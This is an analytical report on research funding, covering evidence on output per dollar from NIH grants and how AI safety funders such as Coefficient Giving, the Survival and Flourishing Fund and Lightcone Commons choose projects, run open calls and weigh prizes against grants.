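Bhattacharya (2021), in *An Empirical Model of R&D Procurement Contests*, estimated quantities of this kind from the department's research and purchasing contracts. In his model, a better contest design would substantially increase the combined benefit to the department and the firms. Simple changes such as inviting more firms could achieve up to half of that gain, but they would leave the department worse off. Output per dollar could therefore rise for society but fall for the agency that pays. These estimates come from a model of how firms would respond, not from an experiment in which the department changed the rules.

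### Longer awards and tolerance of failure

The length of an award and the conditions for renewing it can matter as much as its size. Suppose a scientist can choose a safe project worth 1 or a risky one with a 20% chance of being worth 10. The risky project is worth twice as much on average. If renewal is worth 3 to the scientist and the funder renews only successful projects, the safe project brings the scientist 1 + 3 = 4, while the risky one averages 2 + 0.6 = 2.6. If the funder renews the grant even after a failure, the risky project averages 2 + 3 = 5 and the safe one still brings 4.

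Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. Howard Hughes funds scientists for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more fixed plans. Scientists who moved to Howard Hughes funding then produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than those with NIH grants, and their work moved towards new topics.

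That is good evidence that the whole package changed what these scientists did. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because Howard Hughes funding is also generous and prestigious. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the charity got more research per dollar. Howard Hughes chooses a few scientists who have already done outstanding work, so it can reasonably assume that a failure was bad luck. A funder that renewed everyone's grant after a failure would also keep paying for many poor ideas.

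NIH has tried something similar with its R35 awards, which last longer and are more flexible than R01s. According to the Good Science Project, a group that proposes reforms to American science funding, scientists found fewer applications and more time attractive enough to make up for an expected 12% cut in funding. Unpublished NIH data from 2022 showed slightly higher productivity and citations for R35 holders than for comparable R01 holders. If scientists produced as much with 12% less money, output per dollar rose by about 14%. But they chose whether to apply for an R35, and those who did may have had the most to gain from flexibility.

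Doubling the length of awards cuts the time spent on applications by less than half, because laboratories without grants keep applying. Suppose 800 laboratories want funding and the budget supports 400 at a time. With four-year awards, 100 grants end each year, and their holders compete with the 400 unfunded laboratories for 100 new grants, so the success rate is 20%. With eight-year awards, 450 laboratories compete for 50 grants each year. The number of applications falls by only 10%, but the success rate drops to 11%. Each grant is also worth about twice as much, which gives applicants a reason to put more work into each proposal, and the funder is committed to any mistaken choice for twice as long.

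Block funding goes further in freeing scientists from applications. Japan is a good place to study it because professors there can have both internal block funds and competitive project grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, combined a survey of Japanese research projects with data on the novelty of the resulting papers. On average, projects funded by competitive grants produced more novel papers than those funded by block funds. The researchers had expected the reverse, because reviewers tend to want feasible plans and preliminary results.

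The average combines very different results for different researchers. Papers from competitively funded projects were more novel than those from block-funded projects among high-status researchers, such as senior and male ones, but less novel among junior researchers and women. Wang and colleagues think reviewers are less willing to accept an unusual idea from someone without a strong reputation, which fits Azoulay and Greenblatt's finding that the penalty for risk was larger for new investigators. But researchers with both kinds of money can choose which projects to propose to a funder, so the data can't separate the effect of the funding from the choice of project. The comparison also doesn't measure novelty per dollar.

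NIH uses both approaches. Scientists in its own laboratories don't apply for grants, and outside experts review their work about every four years. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,594 of these internal projects and 97,054 external grants. The external grants cost less per paper and per citation. After adjustment for differences in topic, investigators and collaboration, the internal projects cost less per citation from clinical research, which is closer to NIH's purpose of improving health.

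External grants have an advantage partly because universities pay some of the costs. When Zheng and colleagues raised universities' overheads by 30% to account for this, the external advantage in papers shrank but remained, and the internal advantage in clinical citations grew. They suggest that NIH may hire people whose interests already match its own, so stable funding may not be the cause of its advantage in clinical citations.

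| Study | What varied | Output measured | Effect on output per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren | Winning or losing an NIH grant | Papers | Small gain, about one paper per $1.7m |
| Fortin and Currie | Size of grant | Papers and citations | Lower for larger grants on most measures, unclear for total citations |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Total grants per researcher | Papers and citations | Lower with more money, but sensitive to outliers |
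| Wahls | NIH money per institution | Papers and citation impact | Lower at better-funded institutions |
| Mairesse and colleagues | The same scientist's funding over time | Papers and journal impact | Lower with more money, at least below $1m |
| Howell | Small first award or large second award | Venture capital, patents and revenue | Higher for the small award |
| Bhattacharya | Number of firms and size of reward | Value of research to the government and firms | More firms raise the total benefit but cost the government |
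| Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso | Long, tolerant funding or NIH grants | Highly cited papers and new topics | More of both, but per dollar unknown |
| Wang and colleagues | Competitive or block funding | Novelty of papers | Per dollar unknown; novelty depends on the researcher's status |
| Zheng and colleagues | NIH's own laboratories or external grants | Papers, citations and clinical citations | External grants better for papers, internal projects for clinical citations |

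## Who funds AI safety research, and how do they choose?

Most studies of research funding concern agencies that run open competitions between proposals, but the main funders of AI safety research usually work differently. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker, will probably provide more than half of the field's charitable money in 2026, and it prefers to find or help create the projects it pays for. Researchers also compete in open calls, but probably for a smaller share of the money. Funders have too few people to decide where the money should go, which pushes them towards quick decisions and large grants.

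### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up the organisations a new field needs). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

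The comparison below comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund publicly posted proposals. Many of the figures are Manifund's estimates or the funders' targets.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Mostly its own search, plus open calls on set topics |
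| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No way to apply for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Its own search, with occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Mostly its own search |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | Its own search |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Open rounds |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Open rounds |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No open application |
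| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Open calls on set topics |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Open applications |

On these figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but only if the other funders meet their targets. Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that includes other causes. If those two only repeat their 2025 giving, Astralis gives the $60 million it had raised by August, and the OpenAI Foundation gives the $130 million it said in June it was finalising, Coefficient's share would be about two-thirds. All these shares are approximate because funders sometimes give through one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice.

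### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Published totals for Coefficient's giving in 2025 range from $157 million to $409 million, mostly because they cover different things:

- $157 million is for technical AI safety research alone, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).
- $324 million is the total in the public grants list of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund.
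- $351 million is Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.
- $409 million is Manifund's total, which adds $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks to the $324 million.

The public list is also incomplete and keeps changing. Manifund found that the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Several of the largest grants of 2026 were missing from the list. Coefficient's own figures of $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion are therefore the best guide to growth, since they seem to cover the same kinds of work each year.

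Even that series measures commitments rather than spending. In 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If the full amounts count towards 2026, as NIH's up-front grants count towards a single year's budget, the money available for research is growing more slowly than the totals. Dividing 2026's research output by that year's commitments would then underestimate output per dollar.

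### How Coefficient Giving chooses

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends a possible grant, which then typically needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient Giving has cut other steps, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. It approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

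Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. In September 2026 Coefficient also began Project Tailwind, a search for founders. Anyone can express interest, but Coefficient publishes a list of the organisations it wants to exist. Funding ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow.

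Coefficient also runs ordinary open calls. In 2025 its technical team published a detailed request for proposals, which helped more than triple its spending on technical safety, spread across more than 200 grants. Open calls may therefore account for many of Coefficient's grants, while most of the very large grants go to organisations it already knows or helped to start. The grants to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Tsimerman total about $308 million, nearly a third of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

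### The case for proactive grantmaking

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues in the 2025 letter that many of its best grants went to organisations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder or helped set them up. A funder running an open call can choose only among the applications it receives, so extra money goes to the next-best ones. Persuading someone excellent to start a project adds a new option that is better than most of those, so the money may do much more good than the usual marginal dollar. Berger says such grants take far more work per dollar at first but can produce greater benefits later.

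His main example from AI safety is MATS, a training programme for researchers. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project run by students. It ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

MATS shows that a small early grant can precede a large success, but it is weak evidence about the average early grant. Berger chose this example because it succeeded, and he gives no figures for similar grants that failed. Some of the fellows would have entered the field without MATS. To compare proactive grants with open calls, an evaluator would need the results of every organisation Coefficient tried to start, including the failures, and the staff time each one took.

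A more certain advantage is that nobody spends time writing losing proposals. At the rate in Pollitt and colleagues' British survey, an open competition for the $160 million that went to Resolution would have taken about $19 million worth of applicants' time, though the figure would probably be lower for such a large award.

Berger also warns funders against the common mistake of thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost as subcontractors. A funder that designs the projects itself may never receive the proposal that would have shown it was wrong, whereas funding every proposal above a certain standard lets it learn from applicants who know more than it does.

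### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a very different method, the S-process, which lets donors divide money among several advisers who disagree. SFF's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz joined him for the main round of 2026.

Applicants first ask for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that any of about 40 people can make from an individual budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Receiving one guarantees a place in the main round. The fund's evaluators, called Recommenders, can also admit other applicants.

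The Recommenders then study and discuss the applications. Each Recommender states how much another dollar would be worth to each project at every level of funding, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). For example, a project's first $100,000 might let it hire its only researcher, while its fifth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. The donor likewise states how much it is worth to let each Recommender direct another dollar.

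Software turns these curves into grants. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes it, the participants take turns giving money to whichever project they now value most. Mowshowitz has been an SFF Recommender four times. Suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, can each give away $200,000 in steps of $100,000, and they value the steps as follows:

| Project | Ana, first $100,000 | Ana, second | Ben, first $100,000 | Ben, second |
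|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to P. Ben gives $100,000 to R. Ana values the first step for Q at 7 and the second step for P at 6, so she gives her next $100,000 to Q. Ben would have given to P next, but Ana has already paid for the first step, which he valued at 8, and he values the second at only 2, so he gives another $100,000 to R. P and Q end up with $100,000 each and R with $200,000.

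Only the order of each person's scores matters, so Ben can't win more for R by doubling all of his. He might still gain by hiding his interest in a project he expects Ana to pay for. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little, but thinks the others would notice.

The donors see the results of many such simulations and can adjust the amounts before making a final decision. In 2025, SFF added an artificial Recommender that used the average of everyone's curves.

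A project can win a large grant in this system with one enthusiastic supporter, whereas a panel that averages its scores might turn it down. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended $1.6 million, 97% of it from the three Recommenders in one of the round's three groups. FAR AI, another safety research organisation, got almost three-quarters of its $919,000 from the artificial average, presumably because many Recommenders liked it moderately and few ranked it near the top. Being able to support both kinds of project could be an advantage for SFF, since panels elsewhere may penalise risky research, but nobody seems to have tested whether the S-process picks more productive projects.

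### The 2026 round and its problems

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main round of 2026, more than twice the upper end of its $14–28 million estimate. Tallinn provided $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the fund also exceeded its estimates in 2023 and 2024, and it did so again in 2025. Researchers who use the announced estimate to decide whether to apply will therefore tend to underestimate their chance of winning a grant.

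Applications for the round closed in April, and the recommendations came out more than five months later. SFF's organisers admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", objections from some evaluators and delays. They also declined to carry out some grants that evaluators had recommended. In response, they set up a panel of outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Any system in which one supporter is enough can fund a project that most of the evaluators think is harmful, and the panel partly addresses this weakness.

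Mowshowitz, who served as a Recommender for SFF, describes an overloaded process. After the first screening, Recommenders still faced more than 200 applications, and SFF expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round. That allows about nine minutes per application if no time is spent on meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. He views SFF favourably overall, so his criticism is probably not just a complaint about losing out.

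### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who has worked on several of these funds, started Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses much the same method as SFF but is open to any number of donors. Donors who like the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*), which gives them less reason to wait for somebody else to pay. If a donor with $1 million wants to give a project up to $100,000 and a donor with $3 million wants to give it up to $150,000, they pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000. The second donor then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

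Evaluators don't have to look at every application, so they can keep to subjects they know. They receive 2% of the money donors give on their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. The evaluators' share is slightly more than the cost of reviewers' time in Pollitt and colleagues' survey. The 2% fee gives evaluators a reason to do careful work that donors will trust, but it also rewards them for attracting money whether or not the projects succeed.

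By November, Lightcone Commons expected to move about $45 million in its first round, up from an original forecast of $15–25 million. Such growth can quickly put a part-time adviser in charge of a lot of money, as one evaluator's account, *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (2026), shows. About $5 million was allocated according to the evaluator's list, and 30–40% of that went to people close to the evaluator or involved another conflict of interest. The evaluator had told the donors about these conflicts, and would have spent more time on the list if the eventual sum had been clear.

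Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best able to judge a project often know its staff. NIH, by contrast, can send a proposal to someone at another university who has never met the applicant. Banning conflicted evaluators in AI safety might remove many of the best-informed ones, so disclosure seems a reasonable compromise if donors have time to read the disclosures.

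### Other private funders

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors, so donors give most of the money it directs when they accept its recommendations. Manifund estimates Longview's AI giving at over $60 million in 2025. Longview looks for most projects itself and had no open call in November 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes work on biological threats, cyberattacks, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had named three staff for the programme but hadn't published a list of the grants, so it is unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety research.

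A foundation that depends on an AI company for its wealth has a conflict of interest when it funds research that could count against the company's products. Coefficient has a milder conflict because it invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient and its main donors give their shares in those companies to a malaria charity by default, to keep Coefficient's funding of AI policy independent of the companies' success.

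The sources of small grants to individuals have also changed. The Long-Term Future Fund gave away about $5–6 million a year until 2024, usually in grants of $10,000 to $150,000, but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, which its managers blamed partly on institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. About $2.8 million of its remaining money was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had one full-time employee and no public grants of its own by November.

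Another way to make small grants is *regranting*, in which a donor gives someone else a budget to spend at their own discretion. Manifund's regrantors can fund a project within days, and donors gave about $7 million through its site in the first ten months of 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023 with about one full-time employee. Berger is less enthusiastic about regranting, because moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to another organisation's doesn't necessarily save work. Coefficient still does it when it sees a good case. In September 2026 it handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with a grant to pay for it.

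### Governments and AI companies

Public programmes for AI safety are much smaller than Coefficient's, judging by the known sums. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. That is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026, and some of it is private money from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Its current awards are about $1.5 million each for one year. These programmes look much more like ordinary science funding than Coefficient's largest grants do.

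AI companies also donate some money to safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several charities, put over $10 million into a shared AI Safety Fund that began in late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund now appears to be winding down. In October 2026, the chip maker Nvidia promised computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

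These amounts leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be large. Coefficient Giving says some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company. As an illustration, employing 100 people at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, before computing costs. This suggests that Coefficient's share of all AI safety spending is smaller than its share of grants.

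### Where do researchers compete?

The six funders in Manifund's comparison that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the governments also run open calls on set topics, so researchers can apply for a larger share than that. The share could be much larger if Coefficient still gives a large part of its money through requests for proposals, but its published totals don't separate those grants from the rest.

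Even when funders have no open call, organisations compete, mainly for grantmakers' attention. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the grants it considers most important. Outsiders may struggle to get noticed, since Macroscopic doesn't respond to most of the proposals it receives and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited requests. A researcher who doesn't know any grantmakers may have to impress an organisation that does, or start with one of the small open funds.

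Once an organisation has money, its researchers may face very little competition for it. Nearly all of SFF's recommendations in 2025 were for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend the grant. A researcher at Redwood or Epoch with several years of funding is in some ways more like a scientist with block funding than one who has to win the next NIH grant. The organisation bears the risk of losing funding instead, and unlike a university it may have no income from students, a hospital or government grants to fall back on.

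### Dependence on one funder

A safety organisation can therefore face very high stakes, in the sense of the share of its income that it must win, even if it never enters a formal competition. BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. A single Coefficient grant of $25.6 million is over a third of that. No other funder could easily replace Coefficient for the largest organisations. SFF's whole main round of 2026 would cover only about two-fifths of Resolution's grant.

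A drop in funding can quickly affect many grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because there was less money for projects like those it supported. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year, according to Bergal (2023).

There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Moskovitz is Coefficient's main donor, provided 46% of SFF's main round in 2026 and planned to give about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. If he lost money or changed his mind about AI, all three would have less to give. But different people choose the projects at each funder, so decisions about grants are less concentrated than the funding itself.

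Mowshowitz argues against concentrating judgement. He expects donors to give too much to safe choices and to large regranting organisations that are bureaucratic, cautious and prone to the same mistakes as each other. He thinks they will therefore miss strange projects and small ones. He is a paid evaluator for a platform that offers an alternative, though this doesn't affect the argument itself. He doesn't direct the criticism at Coefficient in particular.

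Adding funders helps much more when they think differently. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects. With only one funder, those projects get nothing. With three funders whose mistakes are independent, all three would reject only 2.7% (0.3³) of good projects. If the three read the same essays and ask the same experts, their mistakes will overlap and the figure will be much closer to 30%.

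Having several funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If three funders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of backing such a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, because some of its research can improve capabilities and some public advocacy may backfire. SFF's advisory panel is meant to catch such projects. Habryka gives evaluators and donors no way to block one another's grants, which protects unpopular ideas but raises the risk of funding a bad one.

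Several funders are trying to reduce recipients' dependence on any single funder. About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges, which pay out only if the organisation raises money from somebody else. These pledges encourage other donors and should make recipients more independent, but they also force small organisations to spend time fundraising, which proactive grants avoid. Lightcone Commons gives matching pledges no special treatment.

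### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving says a lack of staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking teams, or about $23 million per person in 2026. Manifund's estimates for all the funders it compares add up to roughly 140 full-time staff, including operations and communications.

A funder short of staff may prefer large grants, even if small ones yield more research per dollar, because large grants move more money per hour of work. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,200 each. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was worth 17 times as much as all of them together. Even if that grant took a hundred times as much work as one of BlueDot's, it moved far more money per hour.

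Hiring more grantmakers should help, but good candidates could also do safety research or start an organisation. Funders also compete with one another for these candidates. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not announced the winners of two calls it had planned to decide in the summer, though it isn't clear that his departure caused the delay.

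### Speed against scrutiny

Coefficient wants to move quickly because it thinks AI systems with very large effects on society may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Organisations need time to hire and grow, so it considers a dollar now more useful than a dollar in two years. If Coefficient is right, a five-month wait for a decision does significant harm, even when the decision is slightly better.

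A simple calculation shows when a second look is worth the delay. Suppose an extra review takes a month and $20,000 of staff time, and the delay costs 2% of the grant's value. If the review only helps by stopping a worthless project, it is worthwhile when

chance of stopping a worthless project > (2% × size of grant + $20,000) ÷ size of grant.

An extra review of a $50,000 grant would need more than a 42% chance of stopping a mistake to be worthwhile, so a quick decision is clearly better. The chance would have to be above 2.2% for a $10 million grant and above 2.0% for a $160 million grant. Staff time hardly matters for grants this large, so a shortage of grantmakers is a poor reason to skip the review. Urgency is a better reason, because if a month's delay reduced the grant's value by 10%, the review would need at least a 10% chance of stopping a mistake.

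Coefficient cuts steps mainly for grants that are clearly good enough. This fits the evidence from NIH, where reviewers were not very good at ranking the strongest proposals, so more review of such proposals would probably change little. But NIH's mistakes partly average out over thousands of awards, whereas a single mistake about a $160 million organisation does not. Tsimerman's $10 million was an initial grant, so Coefficient has a chance to learn before it gives more. Most of the large, fast grants date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they have gone wrong more often than slower ones.

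A slow process doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny either. SFF's 2026 round took more than five months, but its evaluators had only minutes for the average application. Lightcone Commons tries to give applicants a quick answer by letting selected people make small grants immediately, while leaving the larger decision to the evaluators in the next round. If that round supports the same project, the first part of its money repays the person who made the small grant. Otherwise, that person has less to give next time.

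## What do open calls and prizes for AI safety cost, and what do they yield?

Recent open calls for AI safety work have funded between 5% and 8% of applications, compared with NIH's 13% in 2025. When awards are small and forms are long, the time applicants spend can be worth a large part of the money awarded. Prizes avoid most of the paperwork, but researchers have to pay for the work themselves until they win. Nobody seems to have compared winners with similar losers, so it is unclear how much research these programmes add.

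### Success rates

In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a public website where AI safety projects look for donors, ran a $1 million funding round. According to Manifund, which houses the site, 33 of the 581 applications received funding.

The Corrigibility Research Fund held a smaller round that August. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction from people and to help them find its flaws. The fund received more than 100 applications for about $2.5 million in total, and gave $132,000 to eight of them. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the UK's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 awards.

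Two calls outside AI safety research had similar success rates. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes the funder's call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports on the blog's grant programme for projects of all kinds.

| Call | Applications | Funded | Success rate | Average award |
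|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | $30,303 |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Over 100 | 8 | Under 8% | $16,500 |
| UK Alignment Project | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% | At most £450,000 |
| Coefficient careers call | 474 | 28 | 5.9% | $467,000 |
| ACX Grants | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | Unknown |

The British average is an upper limit because the project's £27 million may also have to pay for later rounds. Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for its $10 million AI safety programme in 2025, an average of about $370,000 each. Manifund does not report the number of applications, so the success rate is unclear.

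Serious applicants had better odds than these rates. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai screened out 143 applications and endorsed 91. If all 33 winners came from the endorsed group, 36% of that group won. Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, considered about a quarter of the applications he received promising, so roughly a third of the promising ones won. But applicants can't easily tell which group they will be in, and they have to do the work of applying either way.

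A project that loses one round can still get funded elsewhere. Harms advised many unsuccessful applicants to try Lightcone Commons. Someone who enters three calls, each with a 5.7% chance of success, has a 16% chance of winning at least one if the decisions are independent. In practice the decisions are correlated, so the figure is probably lower.

Applications can also grow when money is short. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 by 2023 (Bergal 2023, *April 2023*). The fund had to raise its standards while applications were rising.

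### When does applying cost as much as the awards?

A simple calculation gives the point at which applicants as a group give up as much as they receive:

break-even hours = total awards ÷ (number of applications × value of an hour).

If an hour is worth $50, the grantmaking.ai round breaks even at $1,000,000 ÷ (581 × $50), or about 34 hours per application. Put differently, the average application won $1,721, which would pay for about 34 hours of work. How long the applicants actually spent seems to be unknown, but the cost varies enormously over the plausible range:

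| Time per application | Total cost of applicants' time | Share of the $1m |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $7,263 | 0.7% |
| 45 minutes | $21,788 | 2.2% |
| 5 hours | $145,250 | 14.5% |
| 10 hours | $290,500 | 29% |
| 34.4 hours | About $1,000,000 | 100% |

At five hours each, the cost would be close to the 12% or so that applicants bore in the British survey by Pollitt and colleagues. The break-even point is only an upper limit. A round in which everyone spent 30 hours would technically come out ahead, but it would be a terrible way to distribute $1 million unless much of that time also improved the research.

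Some of the work that goes into losing applications is probably useful to the applicants. Several of the Corrigibility Research Fund's winners sent early proposals that Harms more or less rejected, then came back with much better ideas. They might have gained something from the exchange even if they had lost.

The break-even point was at most 26 hours at the Corrigibility Research Fund, but about 550 hours in Coefficient's careers call, where the average application won $27,585. A week spent on a proposal therefore matters little in a competition for large awards but is a serious burden in one for $20,000, so funders of small grants have the most reason to keep their forms short.

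### Shorter forms and shared forms

The application form for BlueDot's Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. Manifund gives no success rate. If it were 5% and the average award were $7,200, as it is across BlueDot's published grants, each application would win $360 on average and take $12.50 worth of the applicant's time at $50 an hour, or 3.5% of the award money. But applicants may spend much longer than 15 minutes planning and polishing their answers, as in Australia, where halving the length of the form didn't reduce the work.

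A short application form also leaves out information. Effective Altruism Grants, an older programme for small and speculative projects, chose brief applications because long ones seemed like too much work for applicants and the funder. It acknowledged that this hurt projects that are hard to explain briefly, and it asked for more detail when it couldn't reach a decision.

The UK Alignment Project used a more formal version of the same idea. It assessed every submission, invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. If a first submission took 10 hours and a full proposal another 60, the two stages would take applicants about 14,000 hours, compared with 56,000 if all 800 wrote full proposals. The saving would be smaller if the first stage attracted more applicants or if they put more work into it, which may be why two-stage applications saved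 little at the National Science Foundation.

Researchers also answer the same questions for several funders. *We're Building grantmaking.ai* describes applicants filling in five slightly different forms, which would take 35 hours at seven hours each. Lightcone Commons now imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so a researcher can reach several donors with one proposal. This saves applicants time without reducing the information reviewers get about each project. A funder that already has a short form could probably save applicants more time by accepting applications written for other funders than by shortening its own form.

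### Reviewing applications that AI helped to write

AI can reduce the time it takes to apply, but it also makes proposals less informative. In the models of grant competitions described earlier, a well-written proposal is evidence of a good idea because poor ideas take longer to present convincingly. That evidence is much weaker if a language model can write a plausible proposal for anybody in minutes.

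Harms describes this problem in the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*. He counted obviously AI-written text against an application, although he knew this could hurt people who weren't fluent in English. He also often learned more from who the applicant was than from the application itself. Relying on who the applicant is makes sense for one funder, but it favors people who are already known, and Harms worried that it would make the field insular.

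Harms also used an AI model to check his decisions. After reading each application himself, he asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to assess 93 of them using his written criteria. The two gave the same verdict 73% of the time, but a reviewer who called every application "not promising" would have agreed with Harms about 75% of the time.

Harms and the model disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases. After looking again, Harms accepted the model's view on about 13% of all applications, usually by rejecting one he had liked at first. This suggests that a single reader's first impression is fairly unreliable. It doesn't show that the model is a better judge, because nobody has checked either set of verdicts against what the applicants later did.

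The checking took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application. At $50 an hour, that is $650, about 0.5% of the money awarded, so a second look is cheap even for a very small fund.

### Prizes for AI safety research

Prizes can spare researchers almost all the work of applying. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) planned to spend more than $100,000 on prizes for good research done that year, with no application required. By the end of September it had paid $75,000, and it hoped to award another $60,000 or more in December. The fund still has to find and judge the research, which can be hard. *AI Safety Prizes*, an essay on possible designs, warns that prizes for the best safety papers would be subjective and might not be a good use of experts' time.

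A prize also shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the researcher. Suppose a project takes six months and has a 50% chance of winning an $80,000 prize, and the researcher needs $30,000 to live on during that time. The researcher makes $10,000 on average, but half the time loses $30,000. Someone with $15,000 in savings can't take that risk, but a professor on a university salary can. A $40,000 grant would cost the funder the same amount on average, and the funder could spread the risk over many projects.

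*AI Safety Prizes* suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, because cash matters more to independent, academic and charity researchers. But many independent researchers are also the least able to wait for the money. The Corrigibility Research Fund's grantees included an undergraduate, a recent philosophy graduate and an independent researcher who, Harms says, depends on such grants. At least some of them probably couldn't have done the work for only the chance of a prize. Entrants risk much less when they only have to submit an idea that takes a few days.

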